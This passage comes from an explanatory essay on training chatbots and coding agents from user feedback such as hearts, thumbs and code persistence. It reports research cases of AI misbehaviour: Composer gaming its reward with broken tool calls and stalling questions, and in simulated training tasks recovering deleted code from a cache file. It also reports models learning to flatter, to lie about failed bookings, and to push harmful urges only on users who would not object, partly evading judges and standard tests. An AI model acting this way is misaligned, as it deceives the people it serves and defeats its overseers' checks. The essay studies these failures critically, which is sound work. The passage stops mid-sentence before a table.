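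This is weak evidence that hearts measure satisfaction. People who already enjoy chatting with an AI may both send more hearts and come back more often, whatever the replies are like. The effect is also small. If half of new users stay, 8% higher odds would mean that about 52% do. A difference of 10 percentage points in the share of messages that get a heart is also very large when only about 0.1% of messages get one.

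### Predicting a heart

Han and colleagues then trained a reward model on a million examples, each with up to ten turns of conversation, the reply, and whether the user had sent a heart. Hearts are rare, so the team overrepresented them, at 10% of the examples. Given one reply that had received a heart and one that hadn't, the model scored the first higher about 85% of the time. It could also forecast how a new release would affect hearts. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none trained to earn hearts, the reward model's average score on 10,000 prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users.

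However, the model was poor at telling true answers from false ones. Users sent hearts for factual answers that seemed correct, but someone who asks when a treaty was signed usually doesn't already know the date. Most of the other hearts went to encouraging messages and friendly endings. Han and colleagues concluded that the model would probably be useful only for improving tone or style.

The reward model also gave lower scores to some proper refusals, because people seldom send a heart when an assistant refuses a request. Filtering such examples out of the training data helped only a little, so the team left them in and relied on a separate safety reward to counteract the effect.

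A side experiment tested whether a model can learn to rank answers from single ratings. The researchers took a public set of paired answers, randomly kept one answer from each pair, and labeled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these single labels was only 3% less accurate at picking the better answer than one trained on the pairs. But because the selection was random, the user's question did not help predict the label. The user's message often does help predict real hearts, since a user who has just written "thanks, good night" is more likely to send one whatever the reply says.

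### Three weights for a heart

Facebook had to decide how many likes an emoji reaction was worth, and Meta had to decide how much weight to give hearts when training its chatbot. Han and colleagues trained three versions that differed only in that weight, which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. All three had a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness, as judged by a model trained on annotators' choices, and 0.3 on safety. Hearts therefore made up 0%, 9% and 23% of the total weight. Each version received at least a million prompts from users randomly assigned to it.

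| | Weight 0 | Weight 0.1 | Weight 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hearts per million prompts | about 1,000 | about 1,097 | about 1,280 |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations in tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The highest weight raised hearts by 28%, which is only about 280 more per million prompts (95% confidence interval 187 to 374). The lower weight raised them by 9.7%, with an interval of 7 to 187 more per million. These intervals treat every prompt as independent, but one person may send dozens, so the true uncertainty is larger and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

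Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% and 16%. These percentages are hard to interpret because only differences between scores are meaningful in the Bradley-Terry model. Under that model, a drop of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the original version's answer about 52% of the time, and a drop of 0.25 means about 56%. These losses are modest, but they can affect any answer, while the highest weight produced one extra heart for about every 3,600 prompts.

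The researchers thought the lower weight gave a healthy balance. They also thought some trade-off was unavoidable, because training used to earn hearts can't also be used to improve helpfulness.

They had chosen hearts partly for the link with retention, but they report live results only for hearts. If the retention analysis measured hearts per message, a rise from 0.1% to 0.128% would correspond to only about 0.02% higher odds of a user staying, which is far too little to justify a 16% lower helpfulness score.

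### How the chatbot learned to say goodbye

People often send a heart as they leave a conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. The reward model therefore learned to score farewells highly, and the chatbot began to say "bye" to people who weren't leaving.

The farewell and the heart had both resulted from a satisfied user's decision to leave. The chatbot couldn't directly cause that decision, but it could say goodbye. At the highest weight, it sometimes did so turn after turn, most often when the user had typed gibberish or just "ok".

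Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. When one user was having a bad day, the original chatbot ended by asking what was on their mind, while the preferred reply ended with encouragement and a list of resources. That may help some people, but the assistant gets less information about what is wrong.

Han and colleagues recorded visible reward hacking only at the highest weight, but lowering the weight reduced the problem without removing it. "Bye" was still nearly three times as common at the lower weight as in the original. In one of their examples from that version, a user said hello and got a reply about how nice it had been to chat.

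The goodbyes may also have inflated the headline result, which counts hearts per prompt. Suppose a group of users sends 1,000 prompts and one heart. If the chatbot cuts their conversations short and they send only 780 prompts but still one heart, the rate rises by 28%. Counting hearts per user would avoid this.

Some of the gain probably came from a change people liked. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, while their average length changed by no more than 2%. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. That might satisfy a company that wanted a warmer companion, but it would be no reason to expect better advice on practical subjects such as tax.

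Han and colleagues controlled the goodbyes mainly by trying different weights. They suggest that a better method would be to reward hearts only when the helpfulness score is also high. In their experiment each reward had its own set of prompts, so a reply could earn a high heart score without being scored for helpfulness. The proposed rule should stop the chatbot from answering "hello" with "goodbye", but it would do less to prevent friendly but mistaken answers that annotators also liked.

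Nie and colleagues, who worked on Meta's AI characters, later found a related fault in reward models trained on user signals. The models gave too much weight to how satisfied a user had seemed earlier in the conversation and too little to the latest reply.

### Rewarding silence in a code editor

Cursor began with a simpler signal, whether programmers accepted its suggestions. Its Tab feature predicts a programmer's next change as they type, and they can press the Tab key to accept it. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that the model behind Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

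They illustrate the training with a reward of 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for showing a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when it has more than a 25% chance of being right. (The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size and on possible further suggestions.) The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

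Together, the two figures mean that programmers got about as much useful help with fewer interruptions. If the old model made 100 suggestions and users accepted 30, the new one would make 79 and users would again accept about 30.

Cursor records when it shows a suggestion and whether the programmer accepts it, so it can treat a rejected suggestion differently from showing none. Meta, by contrast, counted every message without a heart as a failure.

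### A new version every five hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, does larger jobs, reading files, running commands and editing a program in response to a written request. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor trains it on live use. The company releases a version, collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from users' sessions, and turns the users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the result. The cycle takes about five hours.

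Cursor works at this speed because feedback is most useful for training when it concerns the model about to be updated. Feedback on an older version concerns behavior that may already have changed, and training on it raises the risk of reinforcing a habit past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, real-time training increased the persistence of the agent's edits in users' code by 2.28%. Dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues don't give the starting rates or margins of error. If the 2.28% is a relative change and 80 of every 100 edits persisted before, about 82 would persist after. That is a small gain, but a company that can release several versions a day has many chances to add to it.

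Live training only refines a model that is already good. Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* is an interview with Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, and Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure. Cassano pointed out that people won't use a bad model, so it would get no feedback. Composer therefore first learns to reason and use tools on simulated tasks.

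Simulation also lets the model try the same task 16 or 128 times. If 12 of 16 attempts succeed, the other four probably contain mistakes. A real user normally sees one attempt, so a complaint may mean the agent did badly or the task was very hard. A single thumb has the same weakness compared with a choice between two answers. Cursor needs large batches of sessions to average out the effect of task difficulty.

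### Two ways to avoid a bad score

Composer acts on a user's computer through tool calls, which are structured instructions to do things like open a file. Cursor originally threw away any training example that contained an invalid call. Composer then began to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail.

Suppose a success scores 1, a failure scores −1, and the agent has a 20% chance of completing a task. A real attempt scores −0.6 on average, while a broken call gets no score because the example never reaches training. Training makes failed attempts less likely but doesn't penalize broken calls, so they gradually become a larger share of what the agent does. Cursor fixed this by keeping the examples with broken calls and counting them as failures. In this example, a broken call would then score −1, lower than the −0.6 average for a real attempt.

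In the other hack, Composer began asking clarifying questions on risky tasks instead of editing code. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. An agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, so some of this was desirable, but the reward never favored going back to work once the request was clear. Jackson and colleagues write that the share of responses with edits would have fallen sharply if they had left the reward alone. They noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward until the rate of editing was stable.

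This hack exploited the score of zero for doing nothing, the same feature that made Tab's reward work. That score suits a tool that interrupts people with guesses, but when somebody has asked an agent to fix a bug, doing nothing is usually a failure.

Meta's chatbot asked too few questions, and Cursor's agent asked too many. We can't infer from either result how many questions users wanted, because each was an unintended effect of how the company turned behavior into reward.

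### What it means when code stays

Cursor also uses a signal that doesn't require users to click a button. Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, call it the "Keep Rate", the share of the agent's proposed changes that are still in the user's code after a set time. The rate falls if people rewrite the agent's work or ask it to try again. Cursor also uses a language model to check users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message.

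Cursor describes these as ways to test changes to the software around the model. It has not disclosed the exact reward used to train Composer, so outsiders can't tell how much persistence counts in that reward.

Persistence has advantages over hearts. It covers users who never react as well as the few who do, and programmers have a practical reason to remove code that doesn't work. It also allows some time for problems to appear, unlike a thumb pressed straight after an answer.

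But code can stay because nobody has looked at it closely. Amplifying counted public pull requests (proposed changes to a shared program) from Cursor's background agent between late August and mid-October 2026. People merged 72.7% of them, and 93% of the merged ones had no review recorded on GitHub. Some developers may have checked the code elsewhere, and many public projects are hobbies with nobody else to review them. Still, a merge doesn't prove that anyone reviewed the code carefully. *Does AI-Assisted Coding Deliver?* (2025) cites a study in which maintainers merged 83.8% of 567 pull requests from another agent, Claude Code, but leaves open whether such acceptance leads to lasting quality.

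Acceptance also depends on who is judging. Suproteem Sarkar of the University of Chicago studied tens of thousands of Cursor's users. According to Cursor, the study found that senior developers were more likely than junior ones to accept code from agents, while junior developers were more likely to accept suggestions from Tab. Acceptance of agents' code rose by about 6% for each standard deviation of experience. Experts may write better requests or be quicker to see that unfamiliar code is sound. In either case, a change in the mix of users can change the average acceptance rate even if the agent stays the same.

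### Whether users catch the hacks

Jackson and colleagues accept that live training gives a model more to exploit, since every step from data collection to reward can have a flaw. But they argue that hacks are "harder for the model to get away with" because real users want to get something done and are less forgiving than a simulation, where a model that cheats just gets a higher score. Each hack therefore alerts developers to a flaw, as a bug report would.

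When a broken tool call leaves a task undone, a Cursor user can see that and will probably complain. Cursor's signals can be negative or positive. Meta's hearts recorded only approval, so a user irritated by an unwanted goodbye and a contented user who left no heart looked the same in the data. The version that said goodbye most often also got the most hearts, and the researchers found the problem by reading its replies.

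Cursor's own examples support the argument less well. Real users were already using Composer when it learned to avoid edits, and their reactions didn't stop it. Staff had to notice the trend and change the reward. A company can also catch cheating in a simulation without users' help. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes training tasks in which the company deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. In one case the model recovered part of the deleted code's definition from a leftover cache file, and in another it decompiled Java code to reconstruct a missing interface. Cursor found both using automated monitoring tools. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) mentions other odd habits from simulated training, such as leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments. Cursor watched for these and added rewards to discourage them.

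Users are least likely to catch an error that looks like success. Suppose a programmer asks an agent to fix a shop's checkout because a test of the total price is failing. The agent changes the test to expect the wrong total. The test passes, the programmer moves on to the next feature, and the edit stays in the code. The signals that Heule and Katz describe would both be positive.

Timing makes such errors harder to correct. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit. If a customer notices the wrong price three weeks later, Cursor may already have released as many as 100 newer versions. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become less frequent but more informative as agents take on longer jobs, because users will judge a finished result instead of a single edit. That should help with failures that appear by the end of the job, but not with a security hole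 that nobody finds until the following year.

Jackson and colleagues also write that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model. That is true by definition, but both of the hacks they describe happened because the reward didn't capture what users wanted.

Coding is also an unusually favorable case because programs often fail in ways people can see. But Cursor and SpaceX jointly trained Grok 4.5 for work that includes finance and law as well as software, before SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor in August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced. The model's training included trillions of tokens from developers' sessions with agents, according to Cursor's *Grok 4.5 vorgestellt*. Cursor doesn't say in that announcement that users' reactions served as rewards. If the companies extended real-time training to legal work, a contract with a bad clause could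 stay in use for years before anyone had reason to reread it.

### Feedback in words

Some newer methods are designed to learn more from each reaction. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) trains a shopping assistant both on shoppers' behavior and on what they tell it during the conversation, such as a criticism or a comparison with another product. Learning from behavior improved its recommendations, and learning from the comments made it much better at resolving complaints. Training on both worked better than training on either alone, and better than having the model correct itself during the conversation without further training.

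Comments help because they can show what was wrong. In a coding session with hundreds of tool calls, one call to a tool that doesn't exist barely affects the final score, so the model learns little from that mistake. For Composer 2.5, Cursor inserts a short hint where the mistake happened, such as a list of the available tools, and sees how the hint changes the model's next words. It then trains the model to respond that way without the hint. The shopping assistant's training similarly turns a customer's complaint into detailed corrections, though Cursor writes its hints itself.

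With this kind of feedback, Meta's chatbot could have learned from a user who wrote "I wasn't leaving". Similarly, a shopper can tell an assistant that a laptop is too heavy. But neither method can learn from problems that users don't report, and the shopper may not discover the laptop's poor battery until long after the conversation ends.

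## Simulated users: what a model learns from a few gullible or hostile raters

Meta and Cursor reported averages over all their users, which can't show whether a model treats some people worse than others. Testing this directly would mean letting a chatbot give harmful advice to vulnerable people. Williams and colleagues instead trained models on thumbs feedback from simulated users. Their 2024 study was an early demonstration that a model can learn to manipulate only the users who reward it for doing so.

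### Four settings and a simulated thumb

The researchers mostly used Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained to behave safely. They built four settings, with about 130,000 opening situations written by another model:

| Setting | What the user brings | What earned approval | What the model learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Therapy | An urge to gamble, steal, take drugs or the like | Support for the urge | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
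| Booking | A request for a flight, hotel, restaurant table or ticket | Not mentioning that the booking tool had failed | To claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Doubts about trying something risky, such as smoking | A good experience after the user tried it | To leave out the dangers |
| Politics | A question that reveals the user's views | Agreement | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

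To simulate thumbs feedback, the researchers had a language model play the user and rate each reply from 1 to 10. They counted the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down. Out of 3,200 conversations, 200 would get a thumbs up, 200 a thumbs down, and 2,800 neither. They trained the assistant on these labels with KTO, the method for single ratings described earlier, then collected conversations with the updated model and repeated the process until the ratings stopped rising.

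Before training, the model behaved well almost everywhere, except in some of the advice conversations. Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds of training and became more extreme. The model came across manipulative replies by chance; nobody had shown it how to manipulate people.

### Two users in a hundred

In these first experiments, every user was gameable, meaning harmful behavior could lead them to give positive feedback. That is realistic for bookings, since no user can see whether the tool worked, but much less so for therapy, where many people would thank a chatbot for talking them out of gambling.

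The researchers therefore divided the therapy users into two groups. Each conversation came with notes about the user, like the memory some assistants keep. The notes on gameable users included a trait such as trusting the chatbot too readily, while the other users seemed independent and rewarded good advice.

Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the model learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice. Williams and colleagues wrote in a post about the study that the model treated gameable users almost as badly at 2% as when they made up a larger share.

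The notes made these users easy to recognize, so the researchers tried other cues and made half the users gameable. In one version, the two groups differed only in their favorite color. The model learned to target people whose notes mentioned things like a lucky red armband, and it learned this faster than when the notes described them as gullible. The researchers suspected that the word "gullible" had made the model more careful at first. A company that checked only how its assistant treats obviously vulnerable people would miss this pattern.

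In another version, both groups started with identical messages and notes, so the model could tell them apart only by how they continued the conversation. It often confused the two groups, behaving harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of conversations with the others.

### Why the majority can't outvote them

In a made-up example, 10,000 people ask for advice and all of them rate the reply. The 200 gameable users approve of harmful replies and disapprove of proper ones. The other 9,800 do the opposite, and one might expect them to outvote the gameable 2%.

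| What the model does | Thumbs up | Thumbs down |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gives everyone the proper reply | 9,800 | 200 |
| Gives everyone the harmful reply | 200 | 9,800 |
| Gives the harmful reply only to the 200 | 10,000 | 0 |

Averaging ratings protects against a model that behaves harmfully with everyone. But if the model gives the harmful reply only to the 200 users out of 10,000 who wouldn't object, it loses no votes, because the other 9,800 never see that reply. On Reddit, all 10,000 could vote on the same post, and the 9,800 would vote it down.

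In an A/B test, the targeted version would raise approval from 98% to 100%, which would look like a small improvement for everyone. Collecting more ratings wouldn't help either, because with ten times as many users, the targeted version would get 100,000 thumbs up and still no thumbs down.

Having more users may even make it easier for a model to learn to target the gameable ones. Williams and colleagues suspect that the number of gameable examples matters more than their share, since a model can learn to talk about Paris even if far less than 5% of its training data is about Paris. They didn't test this separately.

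Targeting depends on recognizing gameable users. If the model in the example misjudged users as often as it did when both groups started with the same messages, it would give the harmful reply to 150 gameable users and 1,960 others, and would lose far more votes than it gained. If it identified 90% of gameable users and mistook only 1% of the others for them, it would give that reply to 180 gameable users and 98 others, and would gain more votes than it lost. A small group is therefore safer when nothing distinguishes it, but an assistant that remembers its users has much more information for telling them apart.

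Paid raters are harder to exploit in this way, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer. It can still learn tricks that work on raters in general.

A few hostile raters can also do damage. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed that one ordinary user's ratings could plant false claims in models with about 7 billion parameters. The models' general abilities hardly changed, so a standard test of them would not have revealed the problem.

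### Adding safety data

Williams and colleagues first tried to prevent the harm by adding training data from two public collections of human judgments about helpful and harmless answers. Even when this data made up 75% of the training examples, it reduced the harm only slightly in some settings and did little in the therapy setting.

One likely reason is that the lessons of the safety examples didn't conflict with those of the therapy conversations. A model can learn both to refuse a stranger's request for dangerous information and to encourage a particular kind of user to gamble. The general examples didn't cover how to treat a person described in their notes as willing to believe anything the chatbot told them.

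### Filtering with a judge

The second approach was to have another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the conversations and throw out harmful ones before training. The researchers tried a general instruction to look for harm, a written set of principles, and a five-point scale of harm. They also used the rejected replies as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced the harm, but no version was clearly best, and a combination of versions didn't always have the benefits of each.

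Filtering with a judge failed in two ways. In the therapy and politics settings, the judge caught most of the harmful replies, but the model still learned from the milder ones that passed. If the judge rejects anything above 2 on the five-point scale, replies that score 1.2 and 1.8 both pass, and gameable users prefer the second. Training on many such ratings teaches the model that a little more encouragement earns more approval, and it may start writing replies that would score 4, although it never trained on one. In the therapy setting, the judge eventually rejected almost 100% of conversations.

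In those two settings, the same judge could have blocked most of the harmful replies before users saw them. A filter on live replies can therefore work where a filter on training data fails, but an assistant is of little use if the filter blocks nearly all its replies.

In the booking and advice settings, the judge often failed to detect the harm. For bookings, the judge's input showed that the tool had failed, and its instructions said that hiding errors from the user was deception. This stopped the model from claiming that failed bookings had worked. The model then learned to discourage people from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to catch than a false confirmation, which the user will discover by the time they travel.

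GPT-4o-mini is an old model, but newer judges also have trouble with subtle manipulation. *The Customer Never Sees the Goal* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges could spot when customer-service assistants, secretly instructed to promote one option, used a customer's personal troubles to promote it. Models without special training for the task, including GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.6 Flash, averaged at most 62% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Small models trained on labeled examples reached 79%, but did worse on kinds of vulnerability missing from those examples.

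### Why the usual tests missed it

Williams and colleagues then gave their trained models two standard tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language. The first sycophancy test consists of quiz questions with an added remark such as "I think the answer is" followed by a wrong answer. The second measures whether the model comments more kindly on a poem, an argument or a piece of math when the user claims to have written it.

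Most of the harmful models scored about the same as the original, and even the small differences disappeared for the model trained with 2% gameable users. The model from the advice setting scored as less sycophantic even though its advice got worse. Adding safety data improved the therapy model's scores without making it much safer for gameable users, so a company relying on the scores would have thought the remedy had worked.

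The models also behaved badly outside the setting where they had trained. For example, the model from the advice setting lied about bookings. But the tests contained no sign that the user was gameable, and no requests for the kind of help that had led to harmful replies.

The best alternative is to inspect replies separately for each group of users, using the same kinds of conversations the model trained on. Outsiders can't do this without the developer's data. In an online discussion of the study, one of the researchers also expected that adding gullible traits to the standard test questions would produce much worse scores. That would be easy to try, but it only works if the tester knows which trait the model responds to. If that trait is wearing a red armband, for example, adding the word "gullible" may reveal nothing.

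Reading the model's reasoning is no simple solution either. When asked to write out its reasoning before replying, a therapy model nearly always argued that the harmful advice was good for the user. In one case, it wrote that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the user, but recommended the drug anyway, reasoning that "the doctors are wrong, and I am right". The model had never received reward for its written reasoning. A monitor that looked only for an intention to harm the user would have missed most of these cases. The written reasoning may also not reflect how the model arrived at its reply.

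### How much the simulation can show

Williams and colleagues built the incentives for harm into their settings. The booking tool always failed. In the advice setting, users who took the risk had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The researchers acknowledge that this is unrealistic. They wanted to show that manipulation can emerge rather than measure how often it would.

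Their training also relied more heavily on user approval than some commercial training does. Meta, for example, rewarded its chatbot mostly for helpfulness and safety. Such rewards might outweigh the approval of a few gameable users, but only if they reflect the harm, which the judge in the booking setting often missed.

Real ratings are also much rarer. If 2% of a million messages come from gameable users, and one message in a thousand gets a heart, those users supply about 20 hearts. That may be too few to teach a model anything. With a billion messages they would supply about 20,000, so a small company may be safer from this problem than a large one.

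The models were small and the conversations lasted only one or two turns. The same harm appeared in Google's Gemma 2 models, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so it wasn't limited to Llama. The researchers expected better training methods to make manipulation more effective. Better safety training could counter that, and this study can't show which effect would be larger in today's models.

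Jiang and colleagues offer some evidence on newer models, although they gave the models instructions instead of training them on ratings. In one of their examples, an airline customer says money is very tight and asks whether to take a $420 refund or a $150 voucher. The assistant recommended the refund every time when it had no secret goal. When it was secretly told to promote the voucher, it gave the customer's lack of money as a reason to take it. Of 15 models, 12 used customers' distress or money troubles in this way. But GPT-6.1 Sol promoted the company's choice in at most 2.1% of replies, so this behavior isn't inevitable. The study didn't test whether that resistance would survive training on thumbs from gameable users.

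Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, challenge the idea that people's ratings generally reward agreement. In a sample of Chatbot Arena votes, the winning answer was more agreeable than the losing one 28.4% of the time and less agreeable 19.8% of the time. The rest were ties. That is a modest preference, and some of it came from cases in which the user was right. (When the user had made an invalid moral or personal claim, though, the gap was larger, at 23.4 percentage points.)

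A model could still learn to target some users even if the average preference for agreeable answers is weak. If 2% of voters always chose the more agreeable answer and everyone else was neutral, the gap would be at most 2 points, too small to attract much notice. In the same study, placing a profile of the user just before their question made 14 models agree inappropriately about 7 percentage points more often without any further training, which is a reason to worry about memory.

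Some evidence also comes from real people. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how accurately people judged a model's answers before and after training on human feedback, and found that such training can teach a model to convince people that wrong answers are right. Williams and colleagues cite this as support, since paid raters should be harder to mislead than users. In an experiment by Sabour and colleagues, which Jiang and colleagues summarize, advisers based on GPT-4o with a hidden objective raised the odds that people would choose the worse option five- to eightfold. People still rated these advisers as helpful, so a thumbs up from them would have rewarded the manipulation.

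Real chat logs are harder to interpret. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) found that the rest of a conversation was, on average, more than twice as long after either side expressed romantic interest, and more than 50% longer after a chatbot misrepresented its own sentience. People who were already absorbed in a conversation may have sent or prompted such messages, so this doesn't prove that the messages kept them talking. But a company that rewarded long conversations would reward these messages either way.

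### Ordinary audiences

A model can also learn to mislead when nobody in its audience is unusually gullible. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) simulated shoppers who asked a chatbot about three products. Only the chatbot had information about the products' features. Shoppers scored −1 for buying a product that lacked the feature they needed, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product, depending on the price.

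As the chatbot trained on ratings that simulated shoppers gave right after the conversation, satisfaction rose but the shoppers' average score fell below zero, meaning they would have been better off buying nothing. One model claimed that two products had 8K resolution when neither did. When the shoppers rated the chatbot after learning how their purchases had turned out, satisfaction and scores both rose.

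In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen3 and Llama 3.1, to compete for an audience with sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. For each product, candidate or news story, a model wrote two versions, and 20 simulated people with different life stories said which they preferred and why. El and Zou then trained the model on the version that won the most votes. In a second method, the model also learned to predict the audience's comments.

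The study is best known for its most dramatic result, a 7.5% rise in engagement on social media alongside 188.6% more disinformation. The first figure means that the trained Qwen model won about 57.5% of contests against the original, instead of the 50% expected by chance. The second looks less dramatic as a share of all posts. These are the results for the method that used comments:

| Problem | Model | Before training | After training |
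| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Qwen | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Disinformation in social media posts | Llama | 7.78% | 5.53% |
| Disinformation in election messages | Qwen | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Misrepresentation in sales pitches | Llama | 2.28% | 2.60% |

Qwen's increase amounts to about 32 more posts with false information in a test set of 1,024 news stories. Some of the errors were small, such as reporting 80 deaths in a bombing when the source said at least 78. Llama's posts became more accurate. Misrepresentation in Llama's sales pitches rose by only about three pitches in 1,024, less than the variation between repeated checks of the same pitches.

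The paper's summary also combines results from different models. It pairs Llama's 4.9% gain in vote share with Qwen's 22.3% rise in election disinformation. The version of Qwen with that rise gained only 2.4% in vote share.

El and Zou repeated the experiments with an audience described only by facts such as age, education and income. Populist election messages and misleading sales pitches increased again, but election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behavior fell slightly. The increase in populist language is the most dependable finding because it appeared with both models and both audiences, but it is also the one people are most likely to dispute as a sign of harm.

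In a test with real people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2%. This is close to the gain with simulated customers, so the model really had become more persuasive. But the result doesn't show that people rewarded false claims, since only a few percent of the descriptions contained any. El and Zou point out that real users can use what they know to penalize fabrications, which the simulated audience had little chance to do because it saw only the two messages.

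## Studies of the people who rate assistants

Researchers who simulate users must decide in advance what those users will reward. Studies of real people show that raters of assistants resemble voters on Digg and YouTube in several ways. Few people rate, those who do tend to have strong feelings, and many like being told they are right. There is much less evidence on whether raters' tastes change as they use assistants.

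### Who leaves a rating

*Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) examined nine weeks of logs from 372 Google programmers who used the company's internal coding assistant. The programmers sent about 36,000 messages but rated only about 200 answers, or 0.6%.

The programmers' messages contained far more feedback than their thumbs ratings. The researchers had a language model classify the tone of every message that followed an answer. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% were positive, so tone gave a signal 13 times as often as thumbs did. Complaints probably outnumber praise because programmers have to explain what went wrong with a bad answer but can keep working after a good one. However, the classifier matched human judgment in only 75% of the messages the researchers checked.

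Thumbs can give the opposite impression. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Anthropic researchers, analyzed 563,612 interactions that users of the company's assistant, Claude, had rated between late 2024 and November 2025. Users gave 79.8% of them a thumbs up. Google's programmers and Claude's users differ in many ways, so the two results don't conflict. But a company could conclude that its users are delighted or annoyed depending on which signal it reads.

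*Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) examined 5,000 rated conversations with an assistant that guides people through manual tasks. Ratings clustered at one and five stars, the same problem YouTube noticed in 2009. People who completed a task gave 4.17 stars on average, and those who never started one gave 3.05, though some of that gap may reflect how much they wanted to do the task in the first place. Three outside annotators also rated 100 of the conversations, chosen so that the users' ratings averaged 3.0. The annotators were slightly stricter, averaging 2.7, but they saw only the transcripts and couldn't know how the tasks had turned out.

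Even a modest difference in how often satisfied and dissatisfied users leave ratings can distort the approval rate. Suppose 800 of 1,000 users are satisfied and 200 are not. If 1% of the satisfied users and 4% of the dissatisfied ones leave a rating, the company gets eight thumbs up and eight thumbs down. The measured approval rate is 50%, although 80% of users are satisfied.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (2026) simulated feedback with biases like these, and the plain average missed the true quality by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction cut the error to between 4 and 13 points. However, the researchers had to supply rough values for how often thumbs up arrive and how heavily thumbs down outweigh them, which a company can't learn from its thumbs feedback alone.

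### Which conversations draw approval

Ratings also depend on what people use an assistant for. A paper on ChatGPT use, quoted by National Review, found that users rate "Asking" messages, which seek information or advice, more highly than other messages. Asking was growing faster than "Doing", which covers requests for ChatGPT to produce something. ChatGPT's approval rate could therefore rise even if its answers didn't improve.

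Claude's ratings show how hard such changes are to interpret. The monthly figures that Sharma and colleagues published imply that about 76% of ratings were positive in the five months to February 2025, and the share reached 83.7% by October. Over the same year, the share of rated conversations about software development fell, while the shares about mental health and personal relationships grew. Claude may have improved, or people may have been rating different things. The researchers suggest that both may be true, because a model that makes fewer coding mistakes also gets fewer complaints about code.

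The researchers mainly studied conversations that could lead people to hold false beliefs, or to judge or act in ways that don't reflect their own values. In some, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. In others, it wrote every message that a user sent to a romantic interest. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk of this kind got thumbs up more often than average, and the pattern held across topics. Their share of rated conversations also grew, especially after May 2025, but stayed below 10%.

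The change in topics can't fully explain that increase, because the risk also rose within the topics where it was highest. Users may have become more willing to confide in Claude, or more vulnerable people may have started leaving ratings. New Claude models came out around when the increase sped up, but the risk rose over several months instead of jumping when they were released.

A smaller group of conversations contained signs that the harm had already happened. Users who had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me", gave ratings far below average, but those who had come to believe something false gave above-average ratings, presumably because they hadn't noticed the harm.

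These comparisons don't prove that users preferred the risky answers, since nobody knows how the same people would have rated better ones. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless answers. When they used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, the share of risky answers didn't change much. That is better than the raw thumbs would suggest, but the reward model still didn't reliably discourage risky answers.

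### What people reward in an adviser

To find out what people prefer, researchers have to control which answers those people see. An early Anthropic study, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), linked assistants' flattery to the human preferences used in training. It also showed that assistants gave an argument more positive feedback when users said they liked it or had written it.

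In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (released in 2025 and published in *Science* in March 2026), Cheng, Lee and colleagues tested how flattery affects the people who receive it. They first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Reddit users had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

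Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In two of them, people imagined themselves in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, people discussed a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower people scored after the supportive replies, in points on a seven-point scale:

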